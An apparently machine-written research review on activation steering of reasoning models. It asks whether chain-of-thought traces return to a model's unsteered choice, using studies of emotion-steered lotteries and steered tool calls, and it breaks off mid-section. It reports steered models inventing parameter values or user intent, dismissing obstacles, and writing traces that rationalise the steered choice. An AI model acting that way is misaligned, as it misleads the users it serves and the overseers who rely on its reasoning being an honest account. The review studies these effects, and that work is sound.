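# Backtracking and self-correction in reasoning models under activation steering

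## What is a steered reasoning model, and what counts as returning to its own choice?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, researchers add a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations, which pushes the output toward some inclination, such as caution, flattery or a preference for one option. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the trace, before its final answer. The trace gives a steered model a chance to reverse what it has just written. Sometimes the model begins to choose the option the vector pushes it toward, writes a word such as "wait", and ends on the option it would have picked without the vector. Several other behaviours produce similar text, and telling them apart takes more than reading the trace.

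### How a reasoning model gets to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running it then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A reasoning model writes an opening tag, a reasoning trace, a closing tag and then the final answer, generating all of them one token at a time by the same procedure. Each token depends on the text before it, so the trace can affect the answer. If the question is whether to gamble, the token that states the choice may come after several hundred tokens of trace, and its probability depends on those tokens as well as on the question.

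A model's final answer can still differ from the conclusion in its reasoning trace. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, chose between $20 and $30 without steering. In the trace, the model concluded that the right response was "Indifferent", since an AI cannot receive money, but its final answer was the $30. A model's choice here therefore always means what the final answer states, even when the trace favors a different option.

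Much of the research on traces uses DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with open weights and readable traces. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a first version, R1-Zero, which the company trained from an ordinary base model purely by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For each question R1-Zero produced 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward r counted relative to its group:

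A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer in mathematics, coding or logic and one for using the tags properly. It did not constrain the text between the tags. During training, the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became much more common at one point.

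R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It then started again from the base model, trained it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

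DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on R1's outputs. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), this replaced running reinforcement learning on the small models directly. The distilled models therefore learned to write "wait" by imitating text that contained it, whereas R1-Zero learned to do so through reward. Researchers who work on activations often use the distilled models, which are far easier to run than the 671-billion-parameter R1.

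Distillation transferred the habit of backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, while the ordinary models wrote 14.4, and a larger share of the distilled models' sentences backtracked or expressed uncertainty.

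Marjanović and colleagues found that a typical R1 trace restates the problem, works through to a first answer, and then re-examines that answer several times, often going over the same ground (they call this "rumination"). They found a similar pattern in Qwen3 but a very different one in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so a finding about R1-like traces may not hold for every reasoning model. R1-Zero learned to re-check its work from rewards on problems with a right answer. The choices that concern us here, between a safe option and a gamble, usually have no right answer, so any re-checking a model does there probably carries over from mathematics and code.

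### What the vector does

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of the residual stream, where the steering vector is added. The stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps at each token position, and it may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It begins as the embedding, which represents the token numerically. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

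Two consequences matter for steering. Whatever enters the stream at one layer stays there for all the later layers, unless one of them writes in its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly this. And attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, can carry a push on an early token forward to later ones. (Their detailed analysis covered toy models of at most two layers, but large transformers have the same additive stream.)

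To make a steering vector, researchers collect activations at one layer from examples that show the inclination and from examples that do not. The vector v is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean activation with the inclination − mean activation without it

While the model runs, they replace the stream h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. With invented numbers and a stream only two numbers wide: if the average is (3, 1) on fearful text and (1, 2) on neutral text, then v = (2, −1). A stream of (0, 4) becomes (4, 2) at α = 2, and (−4, 6) at α = −2. The weights of the model stay exactly as they were.

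Most of the skill in making a steering vector is in choosing the examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so most of what was unrelated to the inclination cancelled out. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an ordinary chat model, adding their vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept being changed) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Larger multipliers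 degraded the model's free-form text, which is what usually limits how strongly a model can be steered.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied the same formula to reasoning models. The inclination they studied was toward calling a tool, which means handing part of a request to an outside program. They read the activations just before the first token of the trace, averaged them separately for cases where the model went on to call a tool and cases where it went on to answer without one, and subtracted the second average from the first.

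Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers. Esakkiraja and colleagues mostly used 4, 8 and 12, but went up to 30 for one model on one benchmark because its activations there were much larger. Tak and colleagues found their vectors with a probe, a small classifier that predicts an emotion from the activations. They scaled each vector to length one, but the best strengths still ranged from 8 to 10 for one model and from 80 to 100 for another.

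The formula also doesn't specify which tokens to add the vector to, so "steered" can mean rather different things. The vector can be added to the prompt, the trace, the final answer, or all of them. Turner and colleagues added theirs only at the first token position, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. Both studies of reasoning models just described steered the prompt and the generated text together.

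A vector also differs from an instruction in that it adds no text for the model to notice, quote or set aside. When Tak and colleagues told the model in the prompt to act afraid, the model discussed the request in its trace, along with what a frightened person would do. When they added a fear vector instead, the trace took on a frightened tone.

### A sure $5 or a one-in-ten chance of $100

Tak and colleagues open their paper with a choice that makes a good running example. The model can take a guaranteed $5 or gamble on a 10% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of 0.10 × $100 = $10, $5 more than the guaranteed amount.

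With reasoning switched on and no steering, the smaller Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely in their tests, switching sharply from the sure option to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. It should therefore gamble here, although their tests only covered lotteries with chances between 30% and 70%, not 10%.

Suppose a model chooses the gamble in 18 of 20 unsteered runs on the same prompt. The gamble is then its unsteered choice, or "its own choice", meaning the option it picks most often on that prompt without steering. If the software always takes the most probable token, as in the experiments of Tak and colleagues, one run is enough to identify this choice. Both terms describe only a frequency and do not imply that the gamble is correct or that the model has some deeper attachment to it.

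Now the researchers add a fear vector, which should favour the sure $5. Four things can happen, and all four traces below are invented.

The steering may show no effect:

> *(invented)* The gamble pays $100 one time in ten, so it is worth $10 on average. The other option is worth $5. I'll take the gamble.

The model's final answer is the gamble. Perhaps the vector was too weak or was added at the wrong layer, or perhaps the choice does not depend on that direction in the activations.

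The trace may follow the steering without conflict:

> *(invented)* I can have $5 for certain or I can gamble. I don't want to gamble. I'll take the $5.

The final answer is now the sure $5, and the trace never considers what the gamble is worth.

The trace may rationalise the steered choice, which means that it supplies grounds for the $5 instead of questioning it:

> *(invented)* The gamble is worth $10 on average, but averages only matter over many plays, and I play once. I would leave with nothing nine times in ten. The $5 is the sensible choice.

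Plenty of people would accept this argument, and nothing in the trace alone suggests that anything is wrong with it. It counts as a rationalisation because in the unsteered runs the same model, given the same information, picks the gamble.

Or the trace may start toward the steered option and return:

> *(invented)* I'd probably get nothing, and that scares me. The $5 is safe, so I should take it. Wait, the gamble is worth twice as much on average, and if I lose I'm no worse off than now. I'll take the gamble.

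Steering studies usually report the flip rate as their main result. This is the share of prompts on which steering changes the final choice. It cannot separate following from rationalising, because both count as flips, or no effect from a return, because both count as non-flips. In a return, however, the vector clearly had an effect, which the model reversed during its reasoning.

A low flip rate could be misleading as evidence that a model returned to its own choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B toward tool calls on 100 requests where the unsteered model had made no call. The requests came from When2Call, a benchmark on when a tool is appropriate. At a steering strength of 12, 62 of the responses flipped. Two language models acting as judges compared each of the other 38 with its unsteered counterpart and agreed on a label for 35. They found no meaningful difference in 33,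 so in nearly all the cases that didn't flip, steering had left no visible trace in the reasoning.

### A "wait" is not yet a return

Marker words, backtracking steps and returns are easy to run together, partly because the invented return above contains all three.

A marker word, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm", often opens a reconsideration and can be found by text search. A backtracking step is a point in the trace where the model abandons or re-examines what it has just concluded. Venhoff and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the model to drop its current approach and explore another. Under either definition, someone has to read the passage to identify a backtracking step. A run counts as a return if the trace first moves toward the steered option and the final answer is then the unsteered choice, so identifying a return also requires running the model without steering.

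Backtracking can lead a steered model away from its unsteered choice, as a trace printed by Esakkiraja and colleagues shows. A user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B responds that it cannot play music. Steered toward tool calls, it begins the same way, noting that the request is about music, not volume. But after "Wait, maybe", the reasoning shifts to setting the volume to 100. Counting "wait" as a sign of resistance would therefore misclassify this run as resisting the steering.

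Tak and colleagues printed a fear-steered trace from Qwen3-8B in which the model had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. Its unsteered answer was "Indifferent". Under steering at a strength of 100, the model writes that it is shaking, corrects itself with "Wait, no", tries to work out what the question is, writes that it is terrified, and corrects itself again. The corrections concern the tone and the wording of the question and hardly mention the money, although they make the model look as if it is struggling against the vector. Its final answer is the $100 today, so the run counts as a flip. The text also loops and repeats whole sentences, so some of the "waits" may only be a result of strong steering degrading the text. The unsteered trace for the same question contains "wait" too, and the word is common in these models' output with or without steering.

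Visible wavering about the choice itself is better evidence, but the model may still make the choice the steering favours. In the tool-calling study, judges could label a trace "decision instability" if it argued toward one action and then shifted direction. When the researchers steered GLM-Z1-9B, another open reasoning model, away from tool calls on a second benchmark, the judges agreed on this label for 25 runs. In 24 of those, the model made no call, as the steering favoured, so at most one could have been a return to the model's own choice.

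A trace can also return without a marker word such as "wait". If the invented trace had read "The $5 is safe, so I should take it. The gamble is worth twice as much, though, and I'll take that", it would still have returned, but a search for "wait" would have missed it. It is harder to judge how far a trace must go toward the $5 before choosing the gamble counts as a return. "I should take it" is clearly far enough. Remarking that the $5 is safe before choosing the gamble probably is not, since an unsteered model weighing the two options might well write the same sentence.

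## What happens when a steered preference meets a chain of thought?

In three separate studies, letting a steered model think before it answered mostly strengthened the effect of steering and did not, on average, return the model to its unsteered choice. These averages could hide individual traces in which the model did return to that choice. The fullest evidence comes from Tak and colleagues, who steered three reasoning models toward emotions and tested them on financial choices and on moral and social judgments.

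### Sure sums against lotteries

The main lottery test offered a sure sum of $10, $20, $50 or $100 against a gamble with a stated chance of winning. The researchers set the prize so that the gamble was worth between 15% less and 15% more than the sure sum on average. One such choice is $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth 0.40 × $55 = $22 on average. This is a much closer call than the choice between $5 and a one-in-ten chance of $100.

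They then fitted a curve to how often the model gambled:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·ΔEV + b))

Here ΔEV is the gamble's expected value minus the sure sum, τ sets how strongly the choice depends on the money, and b is a general bias toward or away from gambling. With invented values of τ = 1 and b = 0, the model takes a gamble worth $2 more than the sure sum 88% of the time. If fear lowers b to −3, it takes that gamble only 27% of the time, but it still takes one worth $6 more 95% of the time. The model has become more cautious, but its choices still depend on the amounts. If fear instead pushed τ to zero, the curve would be flat and the amounts would no longer affect the choice.

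The researchers built their vectors from GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with emotion labels. They added the vectors at layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and at layers 18 and 19 of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For Qwen3-4B, which they studied most closely, steering strengths between 20 and 40 worked best, and the main experiments used 35. For comparison, they induced emotions through the prompt, adjusting the emotion's strength with words such as "highly".

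Besides the curve, they estimated three quantities that economists use to describe attitudes to risk. The first is how much weight the model gives to a stated probability. The second is an exponent ρ, where the model values x dollars as x^ρ. When ρ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which favours the sure sum. The third is loss aversion, λ, which is roughly how many dollars of possible gain the model needs for each dollar it might lose on a coin flip. The results for Qwen3-4B with thinking on were:

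| | No steering | Fear from the prompt | Fear from a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Switches sharply once the gamble is worth more | Almost never, across the whole range | Less often, but still more as the gamble improves |
| Weight on stated probabilities | Nearly accurate | Even high probabilities count for little | Small and moderate ones count for too little |
| ρ | Close to 1 | Extreme, and unstable across wordings | Falls smoothly from about 0.95 to 0.8 as strength rises |
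| λ | About 1 | No estimate at medium strength, because the model rejected nearly every gamble | Rises from about 1 to about 1.5 |

Prompted fear was also hard to weaken. Even asking for "mild" fear could almost entirely stop Qwen3-4B from gambling, and Qwen3-8B gambled so rarely under prompted fear that the researchers could not fit a stable curve in some settings.

The vector's smaller effect matters most when the options are close in value. At ρ = 0.95, the 40% chance of $55 is worth 0.40 × 55^0.95 ≈ 18.0 to the model and the sure $20 is worth 20^0.95 ≈ 17.2, so it gambles. At ρ = 0.8, the values are about 9.9 and 11.0, so it takes the $20. The 10% chance of $100 is still worth more than the sure $5 at ρ = 0.8, about 4.0 compared with 3.6. For the model to take the $5, fear would also have to make it treat the 10% chance as less than about 9%. That is plausible given how the vector affected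 small probabilities, although the experiments did not test any as low as 10%.

We would expect a model to keep responding to the money under a fear vector if some of its traces started toward the sure sum, recalculated and returned. We would expect the same if the vector made the model slightly more cautious in every run and no trace changed course. The curves can't distinguish between these two cases, and neither can a flip rate.

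At high enough steering strengths, Qwen3-4B's choices became less responsive to expected value, so the model was getting worse at the task, not simply showing more fear. Tak and colleagues saw a milder effect when they checked whether preferences were consistent, for instance whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Consistency dropped modestly under both kinds of steering, and more so as the steering got stronger.

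The pattern of prompts having extreme effects and vectors having gentle ones doesn't always hold. On the fit for ρ, prompted fear sometimes separated Olmo-3-7B's choices from its baseline more cleanly than the vector did. A prompt and a vector for the same emotion can also push in opposite directions. When Qwen3-4B chose between an urn with a known 50/50 mix and one with an unknown mix, prompted sadness made it favour the known urn more, while a sadness vector made it favour that urn less. Neither method reliably shifted the results on a test of whether anger makes judgments more stereotyped.

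### Does thinking weaken the push or carry it?

Tak and colleagues claim that for many tasks steering "remains largely cosmetic without thinking mode". With thinking off, the choice curves were often nearly flat, even where the emotion moved them in the expected direction. On questions about legal blame, an anger vector tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment with thinking on, but the increase shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models with thinking off. Steering only the reasoning trace led to broadly similar choices to steering everything, which fits the idea that the vector works through the reasoning.

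However, if a model's choices barely respond to the money even without steering, it has no clear preference for a vector to move. The flat curves may then come from the model's poor grasp of the task when it can't think, rather than from a general limit on steering.

Vectors can change risky choices even in a model that writes no reasoning trace. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) steered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Google. A vector made by contrasting examples had little effect on the model's choices, but vectors found by matching its activations to its measured risk preferences shifted it toward more or less risk, depending on the sign. The "cosmetic" result may therefore reflect the use of vectors built from emotional text, which have no direct connection to choosing between lotteries.

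Still, there is independent evidence that a chain of thought doesn't average the disturbance away. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, added vectors for six emotions to 23 small models and had them play strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They measured drift, which is the distance between the steered and the unsteered choice as a share of the largest distance possible:

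drift = average of |steered choice − unsteered choice| / (highest choice − lowest choice)

In 18 of the 23 models, drift was larger when the model wrote a chain of thought first. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.158 to 0.239. Most of the 23 were ordinary models that reasoned only because they were prompted to, but Qwen3's own thinking mode also increased drift. In that mode, drift and the number of emotional words both grew with trace length. Lin and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives an early bias more chances to reinforce itself. The causation could also run the other way, since a badly disturbed model may write a longer trace because it keeps repeating itself.

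The random-vector control makes the result harder to interpret as a change of preference. A random vector, representing no emotion, moved Qwen3-4B's choices just as far as the emotion vectors did: 0.245 with a chain of thought and 0.162 without. The emotion vectors hardly moved choices in the direction that studies of people would predict, averaging 0.014 on a scale with a maximum of 1. So the chain of thought made the model more sensitive to disturbances of its activations, whether or not they represented an emotion.

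Lin and colleagues also tried to undo the drift by asking the model to reconsider. They used a simple text classifier to flag some of the traces, then prompted the model a second time to reflect on those cases. Qwen3-4B's drift fell only slightly, from 0.239 to 0.221. Because only flagged cases got the second prompt, this doesn't show how often reconsidering works when the model does it.

Text in the prompt can have the same effect. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose between more and less cautious options after reading positive or negative accounts. The positive accounts raised its share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points with thinking off and by 55 with thinking on. The negative accounts lowered it by 24 points with thinking off and 30 with thinking on, but that difference could easily be chance. This is closer to prompted emotion than to a steering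 vector, but it shows that a reasoning model can end up further from its usual choice after thinking, even with no damage to its activations.

### The trace that begins by shaking

Early in its trace on a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, the fear-steered Qwen3-8B writes, "I'm shaking. Wait, no, that's not right. I need to think about the money." Taken alone, this is a good example of backtracking. The model drops the frightened remark and turns to the task, so a reader might expect it to recover.

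For a sentence or two, the model considers the money, noting that one option pays $100 now and the other pays $105 after a day's wait. Then the fear returns as a question about the risk that the money won't be there tomorrow. The model writes that it may be scared of losing the money, and corrects itself again. This second correction leads to the question of which option is worse, which nobody asked, instead of back to the amounts.

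The model makes that mistake from the start of the trace, where it tries to "figure out which option is worse" although the prompt told it to choose an option. Later it misquotes the prompt, repeating the first sentence twice and then three times. Once, while quoting the answer options, it breaks off in the middle of "Indifferent" and continues with "frightened". The reasoning stops mid-sentence, and the model then answers B, the $100 today.

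The unsteered trace shows the reasoning that backtracking would have required. In it, the model calculated that $100 would earn about five cents in a day at a realistic interest rate, and saw that this was far less than the extra $5. It then wavered for a long time before answering "Indifferent". The steered trace contains none of this calculation and doesn't end on "Indifferent".

This is a breakdown from steering too strongly, at the top of the range that Tak and colleagues found to work best for this model. B is also the answer the same model gave under prompted fear, so the run could be read as an effect of fear. But if the model was still answering which option is worse, B would mean that the $100 today was worse, which is the opposite preference.

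A second vector-steered trace from Qwen3-8B is much more coherent. With an anger vector at a strength of 80, the model chose $30 over $20, as it had without steering. The trace is irritated in tone and includes speculation that the user is testing whether the model is a child who can't handle money. It also briefly raises, then rejects, the possibility that the $30 is a trap. This isn't a return, because the trace never moves toward the $20 or toward indifference, and it's unclear which option anger should have favoured. If anything, the steered trace is more decisive than the unsteered one, which included an argument for "Indifferent" before the answer of $30.

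### Fear in a choice without risk

Tak and colleagues also argue that thinking lets a model rationalise the emotion, and they illustrate this with two traces from Qwen3-4B on a moral question. Option A saves one life for certain. Option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Even B's worst outcome saves more lives than A, so fear of risk gives no reason to prefer A.

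When steered toward fear, the model correctly calculated that B saves 3.5 lives on average and wrote several times that B was the better or correct answer, but it chose A. In its reasoning, it suggested that a frightened person might worry about saving nobody, which cannot happen under B. When steered toward anger, it made the same calculation, weighed it against a duty to save the one life for certain, and chose B.

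In the fear trace, the model argues for a choice that its own arithmetic contradicts. But the fear came from the prompt, and the model's last argument for A is that the user told it to pretend to be afraid. The anger also seems to come from a prompt, since the model mentions that the user brought it up. These examples show how a model reasons about an emotion it has been told to act out. Esakkiraja and colleagues give better evidence that a trace can rationalise a choice produced by a steering vector, though for tool calls rather than preferences.

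The fear trace is still useful because it shows the reverse of a return. The model repeatedly backtracks toward B, but each time it goes back to the instruction and then to A. A steering vector gives the model no instruction to go back to, so it has to find its own reasons for staying with the steered choice. B was probably the model's own choice, but we can't confirm this because the paper includes no unsteered run of this question.

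### Reports of a model going back

No one seems to have published how often a reasoning model steered on a preference, value, risk or moral choice returns to its unsteered choice in its trace. For DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it, the closest reports are informal observations and single examples, and none clearly shows a model undoing a steered preference.

The only direct report on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 is *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the AI interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which match a recognisable idea. The researchers then steered R1 by turning up single features, such as a "Division" feature while R1 was multiplying 1024 by 2, and an "Answer Quickly" feature on a question about the meaning of life.

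Turning a feature up too far in an ordinary model usually makes the output fixate on it and then become incoherent. With some features in R1, the steered behaviour appeared, then disappeared as the strength increased, and R1 returned to its original behaviour. The output became incoherent only at still higher strengths. Goodfire guess that the model detects its own confusion when its activations are too far from normal, and corrects for it. They say they hadn't investigated the effect systematically, and they don't report how often it occurs.

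This is a return to the original behaviour, but perhaps not within a single trace. Goodfire compared outputs at different strengths, which doesn't require any one trace to start toward the steered behaviour and then turn back. There may also be a simpler explanation than self-detection, which is that a feature pushed far outside its usual range stops having its usual effect on later layers. And neither doing division nor answering quickly is a preference between options, so these examples are weak evidence about a choice involving a sure $5.

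They also found that steering failed if it began at the first token of R1's trace, and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Anyone looking for returns in R1 would first have to rule out this kind of failure.

One result from Lin and colleagues resembles the effect in R1. In the 4-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3-VL, a model that also accepts images, drift fell as the emotion vectors got stronger, from 0.67 at a strength of 0.6 to 0.25 at 1.5. In most of their other models, drift rose or stayed flat. But the four values for Qwen3-VL (two-thirds, one half, one half and one quarter) look like fractions of a handful of items, so the decline may well be noise.

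The closest report of resistance to a steered value in a chain of thought concerns gpt-oss-20b, whose traces differ a good deal from R1's. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build a vector for "evil", but the model refused to write the examples they needed. They took the vector from a fine-tuned variant instead and added it to the original model. This brought out the trait, and the remaining refusals appeared inside the chain of thought. These refusals come close to a model reasoning its way back to its own values, but they only count as a return if the trace had first moved toward the harmful answer.

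Resistance of this kind may depend on how a developer trained the model. Zeng and colleagues built a usable vector for all 19 of their general traits in Qwen3-8B, including evil, but gpt-oss-20b resisted several personality traits that were easy to steer in Qwen3-8B. A model trained firmly against a behaviour has a definite default to return to. Few developers would have trained a model firmly for or against taking a sure $5, so steering that preference may meet less resistance.

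The published examples from distilled models show the opposite. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) includes a run of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with a vector for an "arbiter" persona. When the researchers added the vector in the fourth paragraph of the trace, the model committed to a solution and stopped reasoning, so it could not reconsider. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) includes an example in which vectors move the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B toward various safety-related behaviours. The vectors in both examples target how the model reasons, and neither example pits a steered option against the one the model prefers.

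Researchers have collected more self-corrections from models steered off topic than from models with steered preferences. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 of the off-topic kind. A model can check whether it has gone off topic by comparing its text with the question in the prompt. But nothing in the prompt conflicts with a preference for the sure $5, and the model can defend that preference in its chain of thought without making a mistake.

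## When does the reasoning defend the steered choice?

A trace that rationalises the sure $5 may contain nothing false, which makes the rationalisation hard to detect. Rationalisation is easier to study in tool calls. If a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, we can read how a trace that ends in a tool call handles the mismatch. The tool-calling experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on rationalisation under steering.

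### Reading the decision before the first word

Their first question was whether the choice already exists before the model writes any reasoning. They ran Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on requests from When2Call and from parts of BFCL, a second tool-calling benchmark, which pair solvable requests with requests that none of the available tools fit. They recorded the activations just before the first token of the trace and trained a probe on them:

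P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

Here x is the activation and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. The probe's score measures how reliably it ranks a case that ends in a call above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

The score then dropped at about the 5% point of the trace and climbed back to nearly perfect by the end. The early probe's reading matched the reading at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model's choice changed during the reasoning or the early probe was wrong.

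*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also used a probe of this kind, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a task needs a tool. But a probe can only show that the hidden states contain the information. The prompt usually determines whether a suitable tool exists, so the probe may be detecting that fact rather than a decision. Steering is a better test because it changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone.

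### How often steering changed the action

The researchers built their vector from the same early activations and tested it on 100 held-out prompts in each direction. When they steered toward a call, they used prompts where the unsteered model had made none, and when they steered away, they used prompts where it had made one. These are the flip rates at the highest strength:

| | Toward a call, thinking on | Toward a call, thinking off | Away from a call, thinking on | Away from a call, thinking off |
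|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 29% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | – | 11% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | – | 58% | – |

GLM-Z1-9B had no mode without thinking in their setup. (For Qwen3-4B steered away from calls on When2Call, the paper gives 49 flips when it reports flip rates but 45 when it reports trace lengths.)

As a control, they used a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size. It flipped no choices in any model or benchmark. This is a much cleaner result than the one in Lin and colleagues' strategic games, where a random vector moved choices as far as an emotion vector did. It also suggests that few of the tool-call vector's flips were ordinary variation between runs. However, the control may have been a weaker intervention, because the paper describes adding its vector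 during generation, whereas the tool-call vector was also applied to the prompt.

Qwen3-4B flipped more often with thinking on in every comparison at this strength, which fits the finding from emotion steering that a chain of thought strengthens the effect. But steering can also work well with thinking off. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B in this mode in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs where changing the verb changed whether the model called a tool. Adding their vector at one position, just before the first output token, produced a call in every held-out case. In long agent tasks, which they hadn't selected this way, it turned 70% of text replies into calls and removed 36.7% of existing calls.

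*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) steered a model closer in size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which writes no trace. The vector raised its call rate from 7% to 82%. So the 29% and 18% probably have more to do with the particular vector that Esakkiraja and colleagues used. They computed it from the moment before a trace begins, and it may fit the model less well when no trace follows.

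The paper's title, *Therefore I am. I Think*, suggests that the model decides first and reasons afterwards. The flips only partly support this. The vector comes from the moment before the reasoning begins, but the researchers added it to the prompt and to everything the model then wrote. Because the steering continued throughout, the model could have reached the steered action step by step rather than defending an early decision.

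### What the judges found in the traces

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared the steered responses with the unsteered ones and chose one of six labels for every pair. The counts below combine both steered models and both benchmarks at the highest steering strength, and include only the pairs on which the two judges agreed.

| Label, and what the steered response does | Toward a call: flipped | Toward a call: not flipped | Away from a call: flipped | Away from a call: not flipped |
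|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless divergence: argues fluently for a different action | 1 | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Confabulated support: invents facts, parameter values or user intent | 108 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Constraint override: mentions an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation: hedges or re-evaluates much more | 0 | 28 | 29 | 76 |
| Decision instability: argues for one action, then shifts | 4 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
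| No meaningful difference | 0 | 120 | 0 | 119 |
| Total | 161 | 154 | 88 | 199 |

Steering produced a call in 161 cases (flips), and 156 of their traces were labelled as containing an invented fact or a dismissed obstacle. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges found invented support in 53 of 58 flips. A reader can check this rationalisation against the prompt, which doesn't contain the parameter value or the wish that the model attributes to the user.

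When steered away from a tool call, by contrast, models almost never invent support for the steered choice and instead deliberate at length. Long deliberation did not reliably predict whether the decision flipped. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B deliberated at unusual length in 18 of the 27 cases that flipped and in 19 of the 46 that didn't.

The difference between the two directions may come from what each action requires. To call a tool, the model needs a function and a value for every required parameter, and it has to make up whatever the prompt doesn't supply. To decline, it only needs to doubt that the request is complete, which it can do for almost any request. Nobody has tested this conjecture, but it would explain why reversing the vector's sign leads to such different reasoning.

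The labels have some weaknesses. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, so they may have looked for an effect. They also gave "seamless divergence" to three pairs with the same final action, although that label requires different final actions. The paper compares their agreement with a chance level of 1 in 36, which is the chance of both picking one particular label at random, but the chance of their agreeing on any label is 1 in 6. They agreed on 602 of about 800 pairs, which is still well above chance, but by less than the paper implies.

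Nearly all the GLM-Z1-9B runs labelled as decision instability ended on the steered action, as did 36 of the 38 traces with that label across all conditions. More traces that returned to the steered action may have been labelled as inflated deliberation, since each pair got only one label and the judges often disagreed about which of these two to use.

Trace length shows a similar pattern. When steering toward a call flipped Qwen3-4B's action on When2Call, the average trace grew from 420 tokens to 735. When the action didn't flip, the length barely changed, from 158 to 156. Steering away from a call lengthened the traces in both cases, from 537 to 741 tokens when the action flipped and from 208 to 477 when it didn't. GLM-Z1-9B was less consistent. When steering away from calls didn't flip its action, its traces more than doubled in length on BFCL but got slightly shorter on When2Call. A longer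 trace therefore suggests that the vector disturbed the reasoning, but doesn't show whether the action flipped.

### Which way "wait" leads

Esakkiraja and colleagues include four steered traces from Qwen3-4B. In the first, the "Baby Shark" trace, the reasoning turns toward the tool call after "Wait, maybe".

In the second case, the user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model reasons for five sentences and then calls a search tool with the city filled in. When it is steered away from tool calls, its reasoning turns to the format of the city name, because the tool's description gives "New York, NY" as its example. After a "Wait", it quotes that description and raises the possibility that the user should have named a state. The trace is almost three times as long as the unsteered one, and the model tells the user the query is incomplete. Its statements about the description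 are all true, but it gives the example's format far too much weight.

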